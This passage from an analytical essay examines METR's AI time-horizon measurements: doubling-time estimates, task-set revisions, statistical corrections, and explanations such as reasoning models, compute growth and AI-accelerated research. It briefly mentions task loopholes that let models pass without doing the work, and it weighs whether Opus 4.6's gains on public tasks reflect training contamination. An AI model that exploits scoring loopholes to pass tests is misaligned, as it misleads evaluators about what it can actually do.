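| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | 173 days | 136 days | 179 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 166 days | 131 days | 147 days |

The estimate falls steadily down the first column as the slow months of 2023 and early 2024 count for less in the fit. The second column is fairly stable. The third varies too widely to be of much use. A line fitted to 2025 models in late April would have given a doubling time of just over two months. The same fit in late November, before METR had a result for Claude Opus 4.5, would have given about six months.

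The record on the old tasks rose from 94 to 173 minutes in the seven months between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This was less than one doubling, so it was reasonable to think that the fast trend had ended until METR published Claude Opus 4.5's result of 289 minutes in December. In Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025, down from his August estimate of 135 days. He wrote that the strong models at the end of the year had exceeded his expectations.

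The second column contains an unexplained discrepancy. METR's own doubling time for the old tasks since 2024 is 109 days, but an ordinary least squares fit to its published time horizons gives 131. The missing value for o1-preview can't explain the gap. That model set a record between two models with time horizons of 18 and 29 minutes, and any value in that range gives a doubling time between 129 and 134 days. The figures for the new tasks agree more closely. METR's announcement includes new time horizons for five of the nine record-holders since 2024, which give a doubling time of 90 days, compared with METR's 89.

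Extending the fit to newer models doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. The newest models have the longest time horizons, so a fit that runs into 2026 has some of its least reliable measurements at the end of the line, where they have a large effect on the slope.

### Choosing the start date in advance

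Even if the true growth rate never changed, measured time horizons would sometimes rise quickly and sometimes stall. An analyst who starts the line where the chart appears to turn upwards will tend to pick a first point that is below the true trend, and so overestimate the growth rate. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this bias, because they treat the start date as given.

The 2024 start carries some of this risk. On the old tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the last model, the doubling time is 166 days starting from GPT-4, 144 from its November 2023 version, 131 from GPT-4o, and between 139 and 147 from each of the next four record-holders in the fit. GPT-4o, the first record-holder of 2024, therefore gives the fastest growth of these starting points. The 2024 start may have been chosen for other reasons, since 1 January is a natural place to start, but 1 January 2023 and 1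 January 2025 are just as natural, and an analyst who has seen all three results can choose which to report.

Every start date after GPT-4's release gives a doubling time between 131 and 147 days on those tasks. The choice of month after the release matters less than whether the fit includes GPT-4 and its predecessors.

Choosing the start date for a reason unrelated to the time horizons, such as a known change in how developers train models, would avoid most of the difficulty. One candidate is September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. On the old tasks, the record-holders after o1-preview give a doubling time of 139 days. Ideally, the analyst would commit to a date before seeing any results, but it is too late for that here.

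Another option is to use a start date that someone has already named and test it only on later models. METR had singled out 2024 by March 2025, when the newest model in its data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5, the record time horizon doubled about every 115 days on the old tasks and 113 on the new ones, much closer to the 104 days METR had found for 2024 models than to its headline estimate of 212. If the last model included is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead, the doubling time on the old tasks is 165 days, roughly halfway between 104 and 212.

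Analysts also need a rule for choosing the last date. They could, for instance, commit to refitting the trend every 1 January and 1 July, using all record-holders from the previous 24 months. The doubling time would still fluctuate with so few models, but no one could time the fit to follow an especially strong or weak release. Formal tests for a change in slope can also account for a search over many possible dates, but they then require stronger evidence of a change.

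## How new tasks and corrections changed the recent rate

The estimated doubling time also changes when the dates stay fixed and only the measurements change. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026, its estimate fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Both estimates covered almost the same models, but for TH1.1 METR ran them on a revised set of tasks and a new testing platform, which changed their scores.

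### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set were unchanged. The added tasks all came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with faults such as confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Some of these repairs would favour strong models. For instance, fixing a scoring error that rejects correct solutions helps only the models that can produce a correct solution.

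From TH1 to TH1.1, the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose. METR's announcement gives both figures for seven record-holding models since 2023. A least-squares fit to these seven gives a doubling time of 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1, the same as METR's results. The fit can therefore be used to measure how much each model contributed to the change.

| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Share of the change in slope |
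|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 33% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 | 5 | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 | 1% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 121 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 214 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 | 5% |

The three oldest models account for nearly three-quarters of the steeper slope, although GPT-5's 55% rise is the most noticeable change among the recent models. Updating the figures for those three alone would have reduced the doubling time from 165 to 139 days, while updating only the four 2025 models would have reduced it to 154. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* called the faster estimate the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI, but most of the change came from lower estimates of what the models of 2023 and early 2024 could do.

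The effect is easiest to see with three models. GPT-2 keeps its old time horizon of 2 seconds throughout.

| Time horizons used | Days per doubling, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Days per doubling, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 for all three | 203 | 172 |
| TH1.1 for GPT-4 only | 222 | 155 |
| TH1.1 for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 151 |

The old figures showed growth 18% faster after GPT-4 than before it. The new figures raised that to 47%, mostly because GPT-4 was remeasured. Lowering a point in the middle of the line makes the first part flatter and the second part steeper, but hardly changes the average over the whole period. The average doubling time between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 189 to 187 days. This is why METR's long-run estimate stayed at 196 days while its estimate for the period since 2023 dropped by a fifth.

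GPT-4's new time horizon has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. At the bottom of that range, the doubling time would be 267 days before GPT-4 and 129 days after it. At the top, it would be 194 days before and 178 after. A large part of the apparent acceleration at GPT-4 therefore depends on where the model's horizon falls in that range.

METR attributes the changes in scores mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new platform. METR ran the first GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the model, but used the old platform, so the platform can't explain the 35% fall in that model's time horizon.

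The platform may have mattered more for GPT-4o. On the old tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.2 minutes on the old platform and 6.0 on the new one. METR also ran four newer models on both platforms. A line through all five models gives a doubling time of 122 days on the old platform and 105 on the new one, and the difference is almost entirely due to GPT-4o. On the new tasks, most of the gap in GPT-4o's scores disappeared, with 6 minutes on one platform and 5 on the other. GPT-4o is the earliest model in the fit that starts in 2024, so its score strongly affects the slope, and a difference of three minutes is enough to change the estimated doubling time by more than two weeks.

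The new estimate of 131 days is only just inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for an entirely new draw of tasks, but nearly half of TH1.1 came unchanged from TH1, so the shift is larger than chance would normally produce. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different underlying trend. It considers the new set better overall, which seems fair given the faults METR fixed. But it acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and another reasonable selection could have given a different rate.

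### Which errors change the doubling time

An error common to all time horizons leaves the doubling time alone, but one that grows with a model's ability changes it. Suppose that a model with a true time horizon of h gets a measured one of k × h^(1+c). Taking logarithms gives:

log2(measured h) = log2(k) + (1 + c) × log2(h)

The factor k moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The other term multiplies the slope by 1 + c, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by 1 + c. If c is 0.1, a true doubling time of 150 days is measured as about 136 days.

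With two models, c is the number of doublings by which the later model's horizon is overstated relative to the earlier one's, divided by the true number of doublings between them. The same calculation applies to the move from TH1 to TH1.1. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 0.63 doublings and raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.15. Together, these changes add 0.77 doublings to the 5.7 between the two models under TH1, an increase of 13%, which shortens the doubling time from 172 to 151 days.

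On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that grew with model ability. Its software had fitted the success curves with regularization, a common technique that penalizes extreme values. The penalty grew with the square of β, the steepness of the curve, so every curve came out a little too shallow. In a research note for METR later that month, Barry explained that this had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies towards the long end of the set, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at too long a task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the 50% point, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at too short a length.

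The correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the mistake had made progress look too fast. The 131-day estimate was made before the correction. Lowering the time horizons of all four 2025 models in the seven-model fit by the full 20% gives a doubling time of 139 days, so the mistake explains at most a small part of the difference between 131 days and seven months.

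### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the task set

Errors that grow with a model's ability are largest for models near the limit of what the tasks can measure. By early 2026, the best models had reached that limit. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a corrected time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours, so it has few that Opus 4.6 usually fails. The task set was close to saturation, meaning that a model solves too many of the tasks for them to measure it well. Doubling the number of long tasks had helped for a while. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon on TH1 to 2.3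 times on TH1.1, but for Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times.

The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on 5 of the 31 and estimated the other 26. For the METR note, Barry compared repeated attempts at the same tasks, and estimates with later timings. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

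Random errors of this size do not cancel out. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, in the same way that record scores tend to be lucky ones. A model that passes them gets credit for more than it did. Barry tried two ways of gauging the effect:

- Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Several models still had time horizons above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks were not producing the long results.
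- The second method, called SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths and measures how far the time horizons move. It then runs the relationship backwards to guess what noiseless data would have shown. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the success curve. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fit heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. Barry showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while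 its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Barry then tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on any task, some used curves with thicker tails, and some assumed no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Giving all models' curves the same steepness predicted held-out results best. The choice usually made less difference for older models, because the test included plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their 50% horizons.

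The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these problems, which involves training a small chatbot, and from 25% to 100% on another.

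Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thought the scores looked legitimate, because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at problems where the goal is to improve a measurable result. If so, the 40% drop is weak evidence of cheating and mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon at this level.

The next table converts these changes into doubling times, using only GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. It keeps GPT-4's horizon fixed at 3.5 minutes, since most of the changes hardly affect older models.

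| Version of Opus 4.6's result | 50% horizon | Days per doubling since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 12 hours | 138 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 146 |
| SIMEX estimate for noisy task lengths | 8.4 hours | 148 |
| Largest reduction from another curve | 7.8 hours | 150 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 153 |
| Bottom of METR's interval | 5.3 hours | 163 |
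| Top of METR's interval | 66 hours | 104 |

Each analytical change lengthens the doubling time by at most about two weeks. Their effects overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Even a 60% reduction for noisy lengths, the most that Barry thought possible, gives 166 days, well under seven months. The bottom two rows, which reflect the choice of tasks, cover a much wider range. Barry also considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

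The same uncertainty matters more for a fit that starts recently. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the record rose from 320 minutes (5.3 hours) to 12 hours in 73 days, a doubling time of 62 days. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon was 5.3 hours, the record did not rise.

Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, a month before METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. At a doubling time of four months, horizons grow from 12 hours to the 16-hour limit in less than two months, so TH1.1 could not show whether the fast rate continued through 2026.

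Training can also create a bias that grows with time, even if every measurement is accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, developers have explicitly aimed their training at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with automatic scoring. If each new generation of models gets more practice on such problems, time horizons will grow faster than the models' ability at software work in general. The doubling time measured on METR's tasks, though correct for those tasks, would then be too short for software work in general. None of the corrections above would detect this, because the bias affects how well the tasks represent other software work.

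### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR fits its success curve on the assumption that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 models on the TH1.1 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could rise quickly or slowly but never fall.

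The fuller version also estimated a separate difficulty for each task. It allowed for similarities between tasks in the same family and for a model's repeated runs on one task tending to end the same way. If every run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore contain much less information than six runs on different tasks.

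To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the standard curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

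These are the models in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes gains almost two doublings, but Nguyen and Fithian found that its chance of success improves little at any task length. The record time horizon passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of late 2024, so progress over that period looks faster than it was. The flat stretch may also help explain why the GPT-4 results fell so far on TH1.1. Where success rates barely change with task length, a slightly lower success rate can greatly reduce the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

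Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against the idea that the flat stretch created the faster trend since 2024. They estimated each model's ability directly, as a single number on the same scale as task difficulty, without converting it to human time. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to the time horizons from the standard method with equal steepness, and closer to those than to the paper's own improved time horizons.

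The standard method uses a model's results at every task length, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has only a limited effect on it. Its time horizons seem to track ability fairly well, even where they are poor estimates of the task length a model can handle. If ability follows nearly the same path as the time horizons, most of the recent steepening should be in ability too. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

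### Checking the human times

The other reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's late November 2026 check of the human times, changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It accounted for failed attempts, tasks with only a few successful human attempts, and task lengths that were estimated because nobody succeeded. This widened the intervals around the time horizons by 14%.

The formula for c explains why the doubling time barely changed even though counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the oldest model had received the smallest increase and the newest the largest, the difference between them would be 0.2 doublings, or about 3% of the growth since GPT-4. Barry's estimate for noisy task lengths is also compatible with the 10% limit, because reducing Opus 4.6's time horizon by 30% and leaving GPT-4's unchanged lengthens the doubling time by 7%.

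ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have assigned more skilled people to harder tasks. They would finish sooner, so the listed times for the longest tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent models would then deserve longer time horizons, and unlike most of the errors in Barry's note, this one would mean that the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. If the bias halved Claude Opus 4.5's measured time horizon and did not change GPT-4's, correcting it would reduce the doubling time between them from 151 days to 131. The available data could not test for this bias, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

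### METR's November 2026 estimate

METR's third task set, TH2, was meant to restore some headroom above what models could already do. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets, along with more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Using these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, and found similar rates for cheaper and costlier tasks. The models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

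The new estimate of the doubling time is 110 days, with an interval of 64 to 149. Both TH1.1 estimates, 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024, fall inside that interval. The old TH1 estimate of 165 days since 2023 and the 196-day trend since 2019 fall outside it. The new result supports a recent doubling time of roughly two to five months, but it isn't enough to tell whether the rate has changed since TH1.1, because the move from 131 to 110 days is small compared with the interval and the new estimate uses different models as well as different tasks.

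Longer tasks also bring back the problem of uncertain lengths. Finding several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and METR had already relied on estimates for most tasks above eight hours. Shortly before TH2 appeared, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the relationship between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to stay the same beyond 30 hours. A straight-line fit would not reveal a change. If difficulty levels off again among the week-long tasks, time horizons will rise quickly even though models improve little. If difficulty climbs more steeply, time horizons will appear to stall while models keep getting better.

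METR also gave the models work that depends more on judgment, and they did much worse. They designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. They also graded philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended work. A doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore a poor guide to progress on such work.

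## Why progress may have sped up with reasoning models

None of the corrections to METR's measurements brings the recent doubling time back to seven months. If the faster rate is real, reasoning models are the obvious candidate for its cause. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely available one, o1-preview, in September 2024. In the AXRP interview a year later, host Daniel Filan remarked that the models on METR's chart start to rise above the trend line once reasoning models appear.

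### Four shapes the trend could have

There are four main accounts of the data, and each predicts a different picture on METR's logarithmic chart:

- Steady growth with noise. The models scatter around one straight line with a doubling time of about seven months. A run of models above the line is luck, and later models should fall back towards it.
- A lasting change of slope. Two straight lines meet at a corner in 2024. The second is steeper, with a doubling time of about four months, and later models stay on it.
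- A one-time jump. The line climbs steeply for a year or two and then returns to its old slope. The finished chart shows two parallel lines joined by a ramp. Models stay ahead of the old trend but get no further ahead.
- Accelerating growth. The line curves upwards, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

A one-time jump looks the same as a lasting change of slope while it is under way. Accelerating growth is also hard to recognise early. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, time horizons grow about tenfold in the first year, compared with eightfold if every doubling takes four months. Noisy measurements can easily hide that difference. After two years, time horizons have grown about 400-fold with acceleration and 64-fold without it, and after 40 months the accelerating curve reaches infinity. METR rejected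 a hyperbola using only models released up to March 2025, before most of the evidence for a faster rate existed.

Rein's best guess in the interview, made with very low confidence, was a lasting change to a four-month doubling time. He called fitting bent lines to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy", but recalled that the first version of the chart, which his colleague Ben West made in December 2024, already showed a four-month doubling time. Nine months later, Rein judged that rate a much better predictor of new models than the seven-month one.

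### How reasoning training could lengthen time horizons

In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for instance by running tests on the code. Training then makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. The reward applies to the whole attempt, including any steps where the model tested its work, found a mistake and fixed it, so the model can learn these habits without anyone writing examples of them.

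A small gain in reliability can lengthen the time horizon a lot. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that leaves an uncorrected mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. The model could halve its rate either by making half as many mistakes or by correcting half of those it makes. Longer thinking could help in both ways, because the model can compare several plans before acting and check the result afterwards.

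Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and found some direct evidence of better recovery from mistakes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4. The comparison is only suggestive because o1 passed more of the easy tasks, so the two models probably failed on different ones.

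Reinforcement learning suits METR's automatically scored programming tasks well. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If this training caused the faster trend, the trend should be weaker on such work.

### Whether the bend came before o1-preview

If time horizons were already rising quickly before o1-preview was released in September 2024, reasoning models can't be the whole cause. The table uses results from the original tasks because METR's TH1.1 announcement gives no new figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview or o1. The values for the first two come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data. The last column shows what the time horizon would be if it had doubled every seven months from GPT-4 onward.

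| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Days per doubling since the row above | Seven-month trend from GPT-4 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | – | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.2 | 554 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.7 | 37 | 24 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 22 | 358 | 32 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 | 102 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 155 | 55 |
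| o3 (April 2025) | 94 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 | 204 | 94 |

The steepest rise in time horizon came before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before answering, came out 38 days after GPT-4o and had twice its time horizon. o1-preview followed almost three months later, with a time horizon less than a fifth longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In October 2024, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, passed o1-preview with a record time horizon of 29 minutes.

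The June 2024 doubling, from 9 to 19 minutes, is weaker evidence than it looks, though. METR's interval for GPT-4o runs from 4.2 to 18.1 minutes, so GPT-4o may have scored too low. METR also spent weeks adapting its agent software to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The doubling falls in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, so a small improvement could have produced it.

Reinforcement learning may also have helped before reasoning models existed. A developer can use it to train a model on programming problems without teaching the model to think at length, and Anthropic may have done so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In that case, reinforcement learning could explain the earlier rise too, and the release of o1-preview would be the wrong date for the start of its effect.

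The jump in June accounted for about a quarter of the growth between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Even without it, the time horizon doubled every 124 days from o1-preview to GPT-5. Reasoning models can't have started the acceleration, because the June jump came before them, but they could account for most of the growth that followed.

The last column partly supports the steady trend. Every model in the table from GPT-4o to o1 was below the seven-month line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was on it, and o3 was the first clearly above it. On these figures, the fast growth of 2024 only made up for the slow year before it. Catching up doesn't explain the growth in 2025, however. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, while the line had reached only 134, so the model was almost eight months ahead. If the line instead starts from GPT-4's lower TH1.1 result of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is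 already well above it, at 60 minutes against 36.

### The case for a one-time jump

Reinforcement learning started out as a small part of training, so developers could increase it very quickly. For example, a developer that used 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning could raise that to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, without using more computation in total. After that, using all of the computation for reinforcement learning would only double the amount, and any further growth would require more total computation. If the fast rise in time horizons came from this expansion, the fast rise should end when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, may already have been close to that point.

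*METR Time Horizons* makes this argument and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, followed by a return to seven-month doublings. The gain from the faster period would be permanent. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months, equivalent to about two extra years of progress at the seven-month rate.

The strongest early evidence against a sudden leap came from Greenblatt's August 2025 post for Redwood Research. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments that greatly expanded reinforcement learning would produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning without producing any very large jumps in progress. This is still compatible with a ramp spread over two or more years, since each increase might bring modest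 gains.

The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published an estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval entirely below seven months. Either the one-time gain has lasted longer than expected, or another cause has replaced it.

### Whether the gain came from spending more on each answer

Reasoning models also use much more computation when they answer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this extra computation has been the main cause of recent gains. If so, progress should soon slow. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over many users, but longer thinking costs money on every task, and eventually it would be cheaper to hire a person.

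In reply, Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why spending per task has risen. Models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may also cost more to run on a task of a given length. Only the second kind of increase has a ceiling. For example, if a model costs $10 to run on a task that would cost $100 to give to a person, and a later model costs $80 to run on an $800 task, spending has risen eightfold but the model is still ten times cheaper than the person. If instead the cost of running a model on the $100 task rises from $1 to $10, the developer has used half of the room, measured in powers of ten, before the model costs as much as a person.

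Rein's figures suggest that models were not yet close to the ceiling in September 2025. METR allowed a model about eight million tokens per run, which on longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying a person, though Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive. Most models in the original paper stopped improving well below METR's limit, so a larger budget alone would have helped them little.

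Reasoning training enables a model to make good use of a larger budget, so the effects of training and spending are hard to separate, and the disagreement remains unsettled. A better test would hold each model's spending to the same fraction of what it would cost to pay a human for the task, and then compare doubling times.

### Growth in computing power

Another argument treats the whole trend as a result of growing computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that time horizons and the computation that OpenAI uses for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

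growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that experimental compute limits the research. Growth in efficiency is then proportional to growth in experimental compute. If a developer divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, everything in the brackets rises and falls with total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons.

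To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Most of the models' time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, although the trend levelled off for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

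The model explains a steady trend better than an acceleration. To shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, the logarithm of compute would have to grow 1.75 times as fast, so compute would have to multiply by about 7 to 11 each year instead of the previous 3 to 4. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 came without any such increase in compute growth, and concludes that capabilities depend less on total compute than people had thought. Reinforcement learning could fit into the model as a rise in algorithmic efficiency that experimental compute didn't cause.

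Compute growth matters more for later progress. Using OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that slower compute growth from about 2028 would delay the first month-long 50% horizon from 2029 to 2033. Their calculation started from the seven-month doubling trend and left out the possibility that AI systems would do much of the research themselves.

### AI help with AI research

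That possibility now has some support. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. By Cotra's account, METR concluded that the pace may have first picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI automation is probably most of the reason it remains high.

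Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers:

- Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
- Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, multiplying labour by four only doubles the rate of discovery. A rate two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.
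- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra describes the last figure as very uncertain. It is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR trial, which Filan and Rein discussed, software developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

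AI help is unlikely to have caused the original bend, because the same trial found no speed-up from the AI tools of the time. AI help better explains why the fast rate continued into 2026. It could have replaced the effect of expanding reinforcement learning as that effect faded, and the chart would still show a single steep line.

However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes the fast growth after GPT-4o. If that pace doubled and the change carried over directly to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months. METR's estimate of 3.6 months for public models shows little sign of this, though its interval extends almost to two months. Outsiders also can't check the causal claim, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.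 If AI help keeps growing with the models' abilities, it would eventually produce the upward curve of the fourth account.

### What the 80% horizon shows

Some readers of METR's chart thought the 80% horizon showed a one-time jump more clearly. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* described a flat stretch after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and then a return to the earlier slope after o3, with the models now above the old line.

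The first results after o3 fit that description. tdko noted that GPT-5 raised the best 50% horizon from o3's 1 hour 32 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, but the best 80% horizon only from 20 minutes to 25. Another commenter replied that the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, a scenario published that spring in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then set a much longer 50% record, but its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes.

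Claude Opus 4.6 ended the flat period in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. That is about three times o3's figure ten months earlier, or a doubling time of roughly six months, though the two results come from different task sets. The 50% horizon doubled every three to four months over the same ten months. Although Opus 4.6's 50% result had caused a lot of excitement, a commenter pointed out that its 80% result was on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

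But the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the gap between it and the 50% horizon depends only on β, the steepness of the fitted curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 4^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope of the fitted curve, β, is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6. The fitted curves became shallower between o3 and Opus 4.6, so the 50% horizon went from about five times the 80% horizon to about eleven times. This could happen if models became better at hard tasks while still failing some easy ones, if the task lengths contain errors, or if the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

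A few easy tasks seem to account for much of the gap. When Barry counted all of Opus 4.6's tasks under 15 minutes as passed, the factor fell back to between four and five. With that adjustment, the 80% horizon would have doubled about every four months since o3. This somewhat overstates the growth, because o3's result was not adjusted in the same way. But the apparent return to the old slope depends on a small number of failures. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar.

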